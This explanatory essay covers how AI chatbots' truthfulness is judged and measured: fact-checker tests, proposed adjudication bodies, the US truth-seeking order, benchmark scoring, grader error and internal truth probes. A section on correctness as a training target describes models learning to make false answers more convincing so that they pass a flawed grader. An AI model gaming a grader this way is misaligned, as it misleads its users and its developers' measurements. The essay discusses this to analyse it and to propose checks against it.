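Labellers can judge answers quickly and cheaply, but someone testing a finished model can take more trouble, for example by using an authority's answers. The ODI, a British non-profit that studies the use of data, built a benchmark called CitizenQuery-UK from more than 22,000 synthetic questions of the kind citizens ask. It matched them to answers on gov.uk, the British government's website, so civil servants decide which answers count as true. It would be hard to find a better authority on the rate of Capital Gains Tax, since the government sets it, but civil servants would be a poor choice for judging whether the tax does any good.

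Such a key also doesn't cover everything. The ODI found that when it gave models sample answers to imitate, they wrote less and became less accurate, and their answers concentrated on information gov.uk did not support. This is a fair complaint about a chatbot people use to find official rules. But a statement missing from gov.uk can still be true, so somebody has to decide whether "unsupported" should count as "wrong".

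Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun to test chatbots against what it describes in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* as the same editorial standards it applies to claims by public figures. Its first results appeared in October 2026. According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff put the same 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks and annotated the answers by hand. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results, names the five chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and says the questioning began in mid-July.

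The annotators scored answers on five criteria. Factuality covers whether the claims are verifiably accurate, and timeliness covers whether they are current and whether the chatbot allows for its information being out of date. Full Fact also scored transparency about sources and uncertainty, consistency from day to day and between different wordings of a question, and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on democratically important questions. An answer could therefore lose marks for lack of balance without containing anything false, and Full Fact's editors decide what balance requires.

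Full Fact calls the results mixed. On many questions the chatbots were reliable, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But they sometimes presented old information as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied everywhere. For example, voters must show photo identification in a UK general election but not in a Scottish Parliament election. One model failed at least once to produce a coherent answer. Twenty-two questions, even repeated daily, are too few to give an error rate for chatbots in general. The repetition is better evidence about consistency, which a single round of questions would not have shown.

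One question was when England last won a major football trophy. TRT Haber reports that several models correctly answered 2025 on some days and wrongly answered 2022 on others. The women's team won the European Championship in both years, so 2022 would have been right until July 2025. Someone who takes "England" to mean the men's team would answer 1966. The question as reported doesn't specify the men's or women's team, or which trophies count as major. Full Fact's key reasonably settles those points, and only then is there a single right answer. If the men had won the World Cup in July 2026, Full Fact would have had to change the key.

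The answers to questions about office-holders depend even more plainly on the date. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, but DeepSeek still named Starmer on 15 September. That answer would have been true at the start of July. A model with older training data and no web search could still have answered that Starmer was prime minister when that data ended, which would have been true in September too, though less useful. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, thinks the main problem is that chatbots use the same confident tone for correct and outdated answers.

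Some of the other mistakes show that fact-checkers can face fine judgments. Most of the models correctly stated how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, but on 4 August Gemini gave 12,210. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals, which left the arrivals of 1 August in the total. The answer would hardly have misled a user who wanted a rough idea of the scale. But it was wrong, and Gemini could have cited an official figure instead of calculating its own. Gemini and Claude also sometimes gave the weekly rate of support for asylum seekers as £8.86, which the government had replaced with £9.95 in June 2025. That error matters more because someone may be relying on the money.

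Full Fact's verdicts can also influence the answers it tests. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims and fake content circulating online and counted 39 major errors over five months. After it published an article on a claim, some of the chatbots changed their answers, often citing the article. This is an improvement for users, but when Full Fact marks such an answer correct, the match shows only that the chatbot found the article. If the article were mistaken, the chatbot would repeat the mistake and still be marked correct.

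Graders also have to decide how serious a fault must be before it counts. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), an American non-profit group, commissioned tests of seven chatbot products on voters' questions in October 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 5.1% of the answers contained a clear factual error. Counting misleading claims as well raises the failure rate to 10.9%. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had reached Claude partly through its programming interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. IFPG replied that it had compared the interface with the website and found similar results.

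The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports a far higher figure from Forum AI, a start-up. Forum AI's own model, built with advice from experts, found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections from four chatbots. That test was in May and used different questions and a different set of chatbots, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the graders.

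### Clear falsehoods and accountable judges

Because so many of these decisions are matters of judgment, institutions could rule only on the clearest cases. Evans and colleagues proposed something like this in 2021, with a standard that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

The standard applies to what a system said and does not require anyone to prove harm. Evans and colleagues considered a rule against damaging falsehoods, but judging damage means tracing what happened after the user read the statement, which is expensive and would miss people who never learnt that they had been deceived. The standard also does not demand perfection, which Evans and colleagues think is impossible. The acceptable rate of falsehoods could fall as systems improve.

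They describe two kinds of institution that could apply it. An adjudication body would rule on a particular statement after someone challenged it. A certification body would examine a whole system and judge whether it was reliably truthful. An industry could set these up itself, or a government could create them by law.

To check DeepSeek's answer about the prime minister, an adjudicator would need the date of the answer and a newspaper. She would then ask whether DeepSeek should have known better. The case against it is strong if it could search the web. Even if it could not, she could still say that any competent system should recognise that prime ministers change, and should therefore give the date of its information. But she could not rule on "a man of 180 cm is tall", because no system could have recognised it as probably false.

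None of this requires a general definition of truth. The adjudicator has to decide what "unacceptably likely" means, and it would be sensible to accept less risk of error for a drug dose than for the date of a football match. That decision is about the consequences of error, and philosophers of truth have no special authority over it.

Comparing a system with others of its time can excuse the errors they share. If every chatbot repeats the same popular myth, a developer can argue that none of them could have been expected to recognise it as false. An adjudicator could reply that the correction was in any good encyclopedia, but she would then be judging systems by what they could have looked up rather than by how their rivals performed.

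Evans and colleagues worry more about the judges, because nobody knows everything that is true and every mechanism for deciding will make errors. A political faction that gained control of the mechanism could also use it for censorship or propaganda. Even honest judges might entrench today's opinions and make errors in them harder to discover. Evans and colleagues therefore want rules that target egregious untruths and leave room for reasonable people to differ. They would also encourage AI systems to propose unconventional theories, stop adjudicators from relying heavily on precedent, and try to keep the rules from being extended to human speech.

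These precautions help, but someone has to enforce them. A faction strong enough to take over an adjudication body could presumably also change its rules about precedent. A takeover would be harder if the work were split among several bodies that published their reasons and faced criticism from rival fact-checkers. But those bodies would also reach conflicting verdicts, which a developer would have to resolve before training on them.

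### The American "truth-seeking" requirement

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that comply with two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful when users ask for factual information or analysis. It must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favour of dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of one.

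The order defines "LLM" but not "truthful", "objectivity" or "reliable information". It also names no answer key, independent grader or tolerable error rate, and these omissions matter more than the missing definition of truth.

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, told agencies in December 2025 (memorandum M-26-04) to write the two principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. Vendors must supply documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a technical description of the model, and must give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies may ask for more, including the results of the vendor's own evaluations. The guidance relies on these disclosures rather than a common test, so in practice each agency judges whether its vendor has complied. Under the order, an agency that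 ends a contract over non-compliance can charge the vendor for the cost of removing the system.

Supporters of the order have a reasonable case. Any buyer may specify what it wants, and a government that gives its staff a chatbot should want the answers to be true. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them, and people of any politics can call such pictures inaccurate. Full Fact would recognise the requirement to acknowledge uncertainty. The order also says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

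Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, object that the government is using its buying power to push companies towards its own opinions. The order's wording gives this objection some support, because its explanation of DEI lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism alongside the distortion of facts about race and sex. Suppose a user asks an agency's chatbot for evidence on one of these concepts, and it accurately summarises a study in which employers replied more often to applicants with white-sounding names. The "truth-seeking" principle seems to require that summary, but an official who regards the subject as dogma might still report it as a breach of neutrality. The order does not say which principle should prevail.

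The vendor would then have to persuade its own customer. If it could not afford to maintain a separate version for the government, it might also change the model that everyone else uses. Evans and colleagues wanted certification bodies to assess whether systems were truthful, but under the order, the agency that buys a system can also judge its truthfulness, even when the disputed answer is about the agency's own record.

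## How truthfulness is scored, and when a higher score means fewer falsehoods

To tell whether a change made a model more truthful, a developer has to combine many verdicts into a score and compare the scores from before and after the change. A grader can mark a short answer true or false as a whole. Longer answers usually mix truths with errors, so graders split them into separate claims and check each against a source.

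### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions written to elicit popular misconceptions. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues wrote an initial batch of questions, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. The questions are therefore harder than the ones people usually ask, and a score on them is weak evidence of how often a model errs in ordinary use.

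Lin and colleagues count a claim as true if it describes "the literal truth about the real world", a standard they compare to that of Wikipedia or a scientific article. "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false, although an astrologer would accept it. The standard specifies what evidence graders should use without settling the definition of truth.

The graders did not know which model had written each answer. They gave it one of 13 labels, each with a fixed value between 0 and 1, and counted it as true if the value was at least 0.5. "Mostly true" is worth 0.9. When asked how much of the brain people use, a model that answers "I'm not sure of the exact percentage, but I think it's around 10%" gets 0.2, so a hedged myth still counts as false. "I have no comment" gets 1 because it asserts nothing false. The answer "No" to "Why do veins appear blue?" has no truth value, but it gets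 0.5 and so counts as true. A cut-off can therefore discard a lot of detail even when graders have more than two labels.

Graders scored informativeness separately. On that scale "I have no comment" is worth only 0.1 if the question has an answer.

| | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-3, standard prompt | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| Largest GPT-3, cautious prompt | 58.1% | 21.4% |
| Smallest UnifiedQA model | 58.0% | 8.0% |
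| Human participant | 94% | 87% |

The cautious prompt introduced a professor who avoids common myths and replies "I have no comment" unless he is completely certain. With it, GPT-3 gave far fewer false answers, but hardly more answers that were both true and useful. The smallest version of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, matched that truth score with even less informative answers. These models are obsolete, but the pattern is a good reason to ask for both the truth score and the share of answers that are true and useful whenever someone reports a gain in truthfulness.

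### What critics found wrong with the answers

Any error in the answer key passes into the score. Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to pick the true answer from a pair for 100 TruthfulQA questions, and the researcher disagreed with them on 7. They attributed about half of these disagreements to haste, and reworded 43 questions to make them less ambiguous. Without counting that improvement, they roughly estimate that people would dispute 2–6% of their verdicts. A two-point difference between models could therefore come from the key. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) say in *HalluLens* that TruthfulQA contains incorrect reference answers and that developers' training data now includes the benchmark. Some questions, such as whether more than 20% of Americans have passports, also lack a date.

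Raters may have no chance to catch such errors. The rater instructions in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) include some trusted answers, which raters can rely on without having to search.

Because grading free answers is slow, many researchers used a multiple-choice version instead. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) calculated that a simple procedure could in theory pick the right option 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. For example, two of the options for what "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about are smoking weed and smoking marijuana, which mean the same thing, so neither can be the only correct answer.

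The benchmark's creators responded with a version that gives each question one correct and one incorrect option. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* argues that earlier results are probably still valid, since models performed very similarly on the old and new versions. It adds that nearly all models did better with two options than with more, which would be odd if the extra options had been giving clues. The similar performance is better evidence than the higher scores, which are weak support because guessing is right half the time with two options and much less often with five.

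In the new version, too, the wording of the answers hints at which are correct. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, fitted a simple classifier to six features of the wording, such as the answers' length and the number of negations. Without access to the questions, it labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, where chance is 50%. Negation was the most useful feature, because the right reply to a question about a myth is often "no". They then removed the pairs of answers with the most revealing wording until 476 of the 790 pairs were left, on which the classifier did barely better than chance.

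This proves that a program can score well without any knowledge, but not that any particular chatbot did. That possibility matters more if developers train models on such data. Namjoo and colleagues also found that in HaluEval, a set of correct and hallucinated answers, the hallucinated ones averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. A model trained to prefer the correct answers could learn just to give short ones.

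*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) proposes dropping the answer options. The model answers freely, and a second model judges whether its answer matches the reference. This removes the clues that the options give, but the errors in the reference answers remain.

### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics. Marking the whole sentence false would be harsh, as only the last detail is wrong. (Her second prize was in chemistry.) *FActScore* (2023) describes a method for such cases. A grader first splits the text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. Here there are four: that she was born in Warsaw, that she was born in 1867, that she won two Nobel Prizes, and that both were in physics. The grader then checks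 each against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, and computes

score of an answer = supported claims / all claims

which gives 3/4. A model's FActScore is the average over all the prompts it responds to.

According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), this assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every claim matters equally. The last assumption is plainly untrue for many uses, since a medical answer with nine correct claims and a wrong dose would score 90%. The verdicts also depend on the source, so a true claim that the source omits counts as an error. The ODI had the same problem with gov.uk.

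The formula also rewards saying less. A model that writes only that Curie was a scientist scores 100%, and if it declines to write about anybody obscure, those prompts drop out of its average. LongFact, a set of prompts from 2024 that call for long, detailed answers, comes with a score meant to prevent this. It is called F1@K, where K is the number of supported claims that the evaluator thinks an answer ought to contain:

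- *P* = supported claims / all claims
- *R* = supported claims / K, or 1 if that is smaller
- F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If K = 100, a short answer with 20 claims, 19 of them supported, has *P* = 0.95 and *R* = 0.19, so its F1@100 is 0.32. A long answer with 120 claims, 96 of them supported, has *P* = 0.80 and *R* = 0.96, so its F1@100 is 0.87. The long answer scores higher although it contains 24 unsupported claims and the short one contains 1. FActScore would rank the short answer higher. Neither ranking is a mistake, because F1@K also measures how much a reader learns, but a developer who reports a rise in F1@K hasn't shown that the model says fewer false things.

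LongFact's usual grader is SAFE, a program in which a language model extracts the claims, runs five Google searches for each, and decides whether the results support it. The choice of source affects the verdicts somewhat. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia to save money and found very little difference in the outcome. However, its count of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, while its count of unsupported claims, which are the ones that matter for counting falsehoods, correlated at only 0.82.

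### HalluHard

Models now do so well on some older tests that it is hard to tell the models apart. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test with 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test is instructed to cite sources for its factual claims.

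A grader program then extracts the claims and checks whether each one's cited source exists and supports what the model wrote. A claim that fails either check is a hallucination. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model wrote that SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The model cited the right paper, but that paper says the answers should not change over time.

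SAFE could easily miss this, because it reads only the snippets a search engine shows. The HalluHard grader opens the web page or PDF and picks out the relevant passages. For the programming questions, it marks a whole response as hallucinated if the code installs a package, imports a module or calls a function that doesn't exist.

| Hallucination rate | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
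| Claude Opus 4.5, all four subjects | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, all four subjects | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, research: faulty reference | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, research: faulty reference | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, research: source doesn't support claim | 83.9% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, research: source doesn't support claim | 73.8% | 51.6% |

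Web search removed most of the faulty references but left many claims that the cited sources don't support. Fan and colleagues think these claims remain partly because the models could not open the PDFs they found. These errors are harder to notice than an invented title, because someone who clicks on a citation and finds a real paper may well not check whether it supports the claim.

Rates also rose as conversations went on, except in programming. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later, so the models were partly repeating their own mistakes.

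A true claim with the wrong source counts as a hallucination here, so rates of 30% or 60% don't mean that these models' claims were false that often. A model without web search has to cite from memory, which few people could do, and much of the material is deliberately obscure. The figures are more useful to a lawyer or a doctor who wants to know how often they can rely on both a claim and its citation.

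The grading program also makes mistakes. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers about research. The program agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of verdicts about references, but on only 87.9% of verdicts about whether the source supported the claim. On those support verdicts, SAFE agreed with the consensus 81.8% of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. With so few claims, any of these percentages could be off by several points.

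The models in HalluHard date from 2025. *HalluWorld* (2026) includes newer ones and avoids the problem of finding sources by scoring answers against a reference world whose contents the researchers know. On its twelve hardest combinations of level and text format, GPT-5.5 with reasoning hallucinated 17.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning 17.8%. OpenAI's older o3 did slightly better than both, at 15.5%. The researchers picked combinations on which at least five models had hallucinated at least 20% of the time, so the figures show that newer models still hallucinate, but not how often they do so overall.

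### When a flawed grader is good enough

All of these graders make errors, but a developer can still use one of them to measure progress if its errors stay the same. To see why, let

- *p* be the share of answers that are true,
- *s* the chance that a true answer passes the grader, and
- *f* the chance that a false answer passes.

The score *q* is the share of answers that pass. Some of these are true and some are false, so

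*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Suppose that 60 of a model's 100 answers are true, that true answers pass 95% of the time and that false ones pass 10% of the time. Then 57 true answers and 4 false ones pass, and the score is 0.61. If training changes *p* to *p'* while *s* and *f* stay the same, subtracting the old score from the new one gives

*q'* − *q* = (*s* − *f*)(*p'* − *p*)

The score therefore rises whenever the share of true answers does, if the grader passes true answers more often than false ones. If *p* goes from 0.60 to 0.70, the score rises by 0.85 × 0.10, to 0.695. The developer can conclude that the model has improved without knowing the values of *s* and *f*, as long as they know that neither has changed.

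A much worse grader would also work in principle. With *s* = 0.60 and *f* = 0.50, the same improvement raises the score from 0.56 to 0.57. But on a test with 817 questions, chance alone typically moves a score in this range by almost two points, so the developer couldn't distinguish this one-point gain from chance. The developer would need about 70 times as many questions to see the improvement as clearly as with the better grader.

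Now suppose the model gives no more true answers than before, but its false answers become more convincing, so 30% of them pass. The score is then 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.69.

| | True answers (*p*) | False answers that pass (*f*) | Score (*q*) | Share of passed answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 0.61 | 7% |
| More true answers | 70% | 10% | 0.695 | 4% |
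| More convincing false answers | 60% | 30% | 0.69 | 17% |

The gain in score is almost the same in both cases, though the model became more truthful in only one of them. If all three quantities change, then

*q'* − *q* = (*s* − *f*)(*p'* − *p*) + *p'*(*s'* − *s*) + (1 − *p'*)(*f'* − *f*)

Only the first term reflects a change in the share of true answers, while the others reflect changes in how the grader scores true and false answers.

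A grader's error rates vary with the answers it grades. Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3, called GPT-judge, to stand in for the human graders of TruthfulQA. The human graders had marked 58% of each model's answers true for the smallest UnifiedQA model and GPT-3 with the cautious prompt. GPT-judge marked 63.2% of UnifiedQA's answers true and 57.2% of GPT-3's, a difference of six points between two models that the human graders had scored equally.

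The published figures also allow an estimate of *f*, if they all describe the same version of GPT-judge. Its verdicts matched human judgments on 86.8% of UnifiedQA's answers. Let *T* be the share of answers that were true and passed, and *F* the share that were false and passed. Then *T* + *F* = 0.632 and *T* + (0.42 − *F*) = 0.868, so *F* = 0.092, which is 22% of UnifiedQA's false answers. The same calculation for GPT-3 gives only 5%.

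True answers can also be scored as false. GPT-judge made errors on long and qualified answers, and it marked as false a person's correct explanation of why astronauts on the space station float. A model that learned to explain things this carefully could become more truthful but score lower.

### Correctness as a target

If nobody trains on a test or selects models by it, there is no particular reason for *f* to rise. But once a developer rewards a model for passing, training reinforces any answer that passes, true or false. Bang and colleagues mention this danger as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target.

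How far training goes wrong probably depends on what the model can do most easily. If it already represents the right answer but was repeating a myth by imitation, the reward should lead it to give the right answer. If it has never seen the fact, it can't learn that fact from passing or failing other questions, but it can learn which style of answer tends to pass. The risk is therefore greatest for obscure claims, which are also the hardest for graders to judge.

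The HalluHard figures show how large *f* can be for a plausible grader. Suppose a developer rewarded GPT-5.2 for citing real sources without checking whether they supported its claims. With web search, only 6.4% of the model's claims about research had a faulty reference, but 51.6% weren't supported by the cited source, so the grader would pass at least seven in eight of the unsupported claims. The developer would see the rate of faulty references fall from 28.1% to 6.4% when search was switched on, and might think the problem nearly solved.

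Benchmarks can still be useful for training, but the grader that supplies the reward is a poor choice for measuring the result, because training may have favored outputs that the grader wrongly scores highly.

### Checks that separate the two cases

The most direct check is to have an independent grader recheck answers that passed. In the example above, a specialist checking 100 of them would expect to find about 4 false ones if the model had become more truthful, and about 17 if its false answers had become more convincing. She should look the claims up, because an answer written to convince may convince her too. A second language model is a weaker check because it may make the same errors as the first grader.

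Evaluators more often re-examine the answers that failed. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), OpenAI's paper on SimpleQA, reports a check in which a person answered 1,000 of the questions and ChatGPT marked 56 of the answers wrong. The researchers re-examined those 56 and found that 15 were right. If all 944 answers that passed were also right, *s* is 944/959, or about 98%. But a developer needs to know whether any false answers passed, and this estimate assumes that none did. The researchers make the same assumption when they estimate that about 3% of the benchmark's own answers are faulty.

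**Fresh questions** show whether a model has learned more than the answers to a particular test. Bang and colleagues generate new questions for each evaluation, so there is no fixed set to leak into the training data. One of their tests asks about animals, medicines and businesses with invented names. Any description a model gives of these is false. GPT-4o failed to abstain in 42% of cases and the largest Llama 3.1 model in 7%. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score, so the test needs to be paired with questions about real things. Success with invented names may also not carry over to obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more readily about fabricated papers and artworks than about little-known genuine ones, which they tended to get wrong.

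Varying the form of the questions also helps. Lin and colleagues turned their questions into ordinary ones by changing a few words, so that "Can people turn into pillars of salt?" became "Can people turn into trees?" A developer who suspects that a model has only learned to say "no" should add questions about surprising things that are true.

New questions do little to catch convincing falsehoods if the same grader marks the answers, because that grader will keep passing the falsehoods. The answers need to be marked by an independent grader.

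The remaining check is to report **counts of claims and refusals** next to the score. Refusals account for most of the cautious prompt's effect on GPT-3, and making fewer claims can raise a model's FActScore even if it has learned nothing. A score can also improve while the number of falsehoods rises. When Fan and colleagues raised Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high on legal questions, its hallucination rate fell from 46.2% to 44.8%, but it made more claims. The number they sampled rose from 1,184 to 1,454, so the number of hallucinated claims in the sample rose from about 550 to about 650.

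## How a probe separates true from false statements inside a model

A grader who sees only a model's text may accept a false statement because it is well written. The model's hidden states may offer better evidence. Suppose a model reading "The city of Baghdad is in China" computes internally that the statement is false, and does so in much the same way for a false statement about a Spanish word. A developer could then find this signal using statements she has checked, and use it to assess statements she can't check.

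She wouldn't need a definition of truth to do this, because every major theory gives such simple statements the same labels. If these statements are enough to find the signal, the model has already done most of the hard work of learning what is true during pretraining. This is the best reason to think that truthfulness is a tractable problem. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) goes further and suggests that developers may not need an external source of true labels.

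The argument can fail in several ways. The model may have no internal signal that tracks truth, or the developer may instead find a property that matches truth only on the easy examples. The signal may also be real but provide no information beyond the model's output probabilities, which would make the probe unnecessary.

### Choosing a hidden state

The language model LLaMA-2-13B has 40 layers, so it computes 40 vectors, called hidden states, for every token. A probe usually reads just one of them. To find a good one to read, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, swapped hidden states between two texts. The first text contained two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" for the model to label. The second replaced Chicago with Toronto, which changed the correct label from FALSE to TRUE. They ran the model on the Chicago text, replaced one hidden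 state with its counterpart from the Toronto text, and measured how much more probable TRUE became.

Replacing the states at the city's name had a large effect, as expected, and so did replacing those at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to print its answer. Replacing the states at the end of the statement, including the one at the full stop, also had an effect. A full stop carries no information about Canada, so the model has probably stored a summary of the sentence there. For this model, they fitted their probes to the state at the full stop in layer 15. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), which tests several kinds of probe on other models, also finds that accuracy peaks in the middle layers.

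### Fitting a direction to labelled statements

Let **x** be the hidden state at the full stop. The standard probe is logistic regression, which computes

probability that the statement is true = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

The dot means multiplying each number in **x** by the matching number in **w** and adding the results. Fitting the probe means adjusting **w** and *b* until the true statements in the training set score near 1 and the false ones near 0. Researchers call **w** a truth direction because it can be pictured as an arrow in the space of hidden states. The further a state lies along the arrow, the more likely the probe rates the statement to be true.

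Marks and Tegmark propose something simpler. They average the hidden states of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

**θ** = **μ**(true) − **μ**(false)

After shifting the data so that its overall mean is zero, they use σ(**θ** · **x**) as the probe.

These methods can give different directions. Imagine hidden states with only two numbers. Truth adds 1 to the first number and falsity subtracts 1, while the fame of the city adds the same amount, anywhere from −3 to 3, to both numbers. If fame is unrelated to truth, it averages out, and the difference between the means is (2, 0). This is the direction in which truth is stored, but it makes a poor classifier because a false statement about a very famous city has −1 + 3 = 2 as its first number and is classified as true. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1) instead. Subtracting the second number from the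 first cancels the fame and leaves 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one.

So the best direction for sorting statements may be the wrong one for changing them. Marks and Tegmark get the benefit of both by keeping **θ** as the direction and using a corrected formula to classify:

probability = σ(**θ**ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ **x**)

**Σ** is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in **x** vary together among statements with the same label. In the example, the correction turns (2, 0) back into a multiple of (1, −1). The correction is applied only when the test statements come from the same set as the training statements, since a different set may have different patterns of interference.

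The statements were deliberately simple. They were about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." In the 13- and 70-billion-weight versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained only on number comparisons labelled the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. This is good evidence of a general signal of truth, because number comparisons and Spanish translations have little in common except that they can be true or false. The smallest version tested, with 7 billion weights, gave weaker results.

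A probe might still be detecting how probable the text is, because probable text is often true. Negation helps separate the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. This probe did worse than chance on sets of statements where the probable ones tended to be false, so probability alone cannot explain the truth probes' success.

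They also tested whether the model uses the directions the probes found. They gave it false statements about Spanish words, added a probe's direction to the hidden states at the end of each statement, and asked it to label the statement TRUE or FALSE. A score of 0 meant the direction had no effect, and a score of 1 meant the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, the difference-in-means direction scored 0.85 and the logistic regression direction scored 0.33, though the two probes classified the statements about equally well.

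Another result weakens this apparently strong evidence that the difference in means is the model's own truth direction. The direction from the probable and improbable text scored 0.70 in the same test, although it failed to separate true statements from false ones. Evidently, a direction can change the model's verdict without representing truth. The score may be due to the close correlation between truth and probability in the Spanish translations (0.95).

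Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, so they could not tell whether their probe detects that a statement is true or that it is commonly believed.

A straight direction seems to be enough to separate true statements from false ones. *How Context Shapes Truth* finds that small neural networks, which can learn curved boundaries, make less accurate probes than logistic regression. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), the two kinds of probe give nearly identical results at each layer across three families of models.

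### Finding a direction without labels

Burns and colleagues wanted a method for questions whose answers no human can grade. Their contrast-consistent search takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes it once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One version must be true and the other false, and the method doesn't need anyone to label which is which.

The versions also differ because one contains "Yes" and the other "No". To remove this difference, the method subtracts from each "Yes" state the average of all the "Yes" states, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then gives the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, and training adjusts it to minimise the average over all questions of

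(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving everything 0.5, so the second term penalises it unless one of the probabilities is close to zero.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

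To answer a question, the method averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. With 0.9 and 0.2 this gives 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

The formula replaces labels with two principles of logic. The first is that a claim and its negation cannot both be true, which is close to the assumption that let Regnault compare thermometers. The second is that one of them must be true, which is harmless for the claim about cats. But for "a man of 180 cm is tall", training would push the probe towards classifying it firmly as true or false, even if it is neither definitely true nor definitely false.

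The formula also doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true". A probe that gave 0 to every true statement and 1 to every false one would have a loss of zero, just like a perfect probe. Burns and colleagues scored each test both ways and kept the higher accuracy, which requires some knowledge of the right answers. They suggest using statements joined by "and" instead. If the probe puts two statements at opposite ends, one of them should be false, so joining them with "and" should produce a false statement. The end where the probe puts the joined statement is then the false end. Bashkansky (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used this idea to make the method work without any labels.

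Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions, including the sentiment of film reviews and the topics of news stories. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the questions. For the other five, their method, which uses no labels, was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own output probabilities, adjusted so that each answer came up half the time, gave an accuracy of 67.2%. Logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%, so doing without labels lowered accuracy by 12.5 percentage points.

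They also put absurd answers before the questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. One model's output accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's internal signal seems to have survived when its answers went wrong, but correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the model may just have reacted badly to an unfamiliar prompt. Most of the other models were hardly affected.

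GPT-J was the only model tested that generates text from left to right, as today's chatbots do. The method's accuracy was lowest on this model, at 61.7%. Bashkansky investigated this weakness and reports some improvement. The outcome also depended on the random numbers used to start training, so Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, rewrote the problem so that it can be solved directly, with similar accuracy and no random start.

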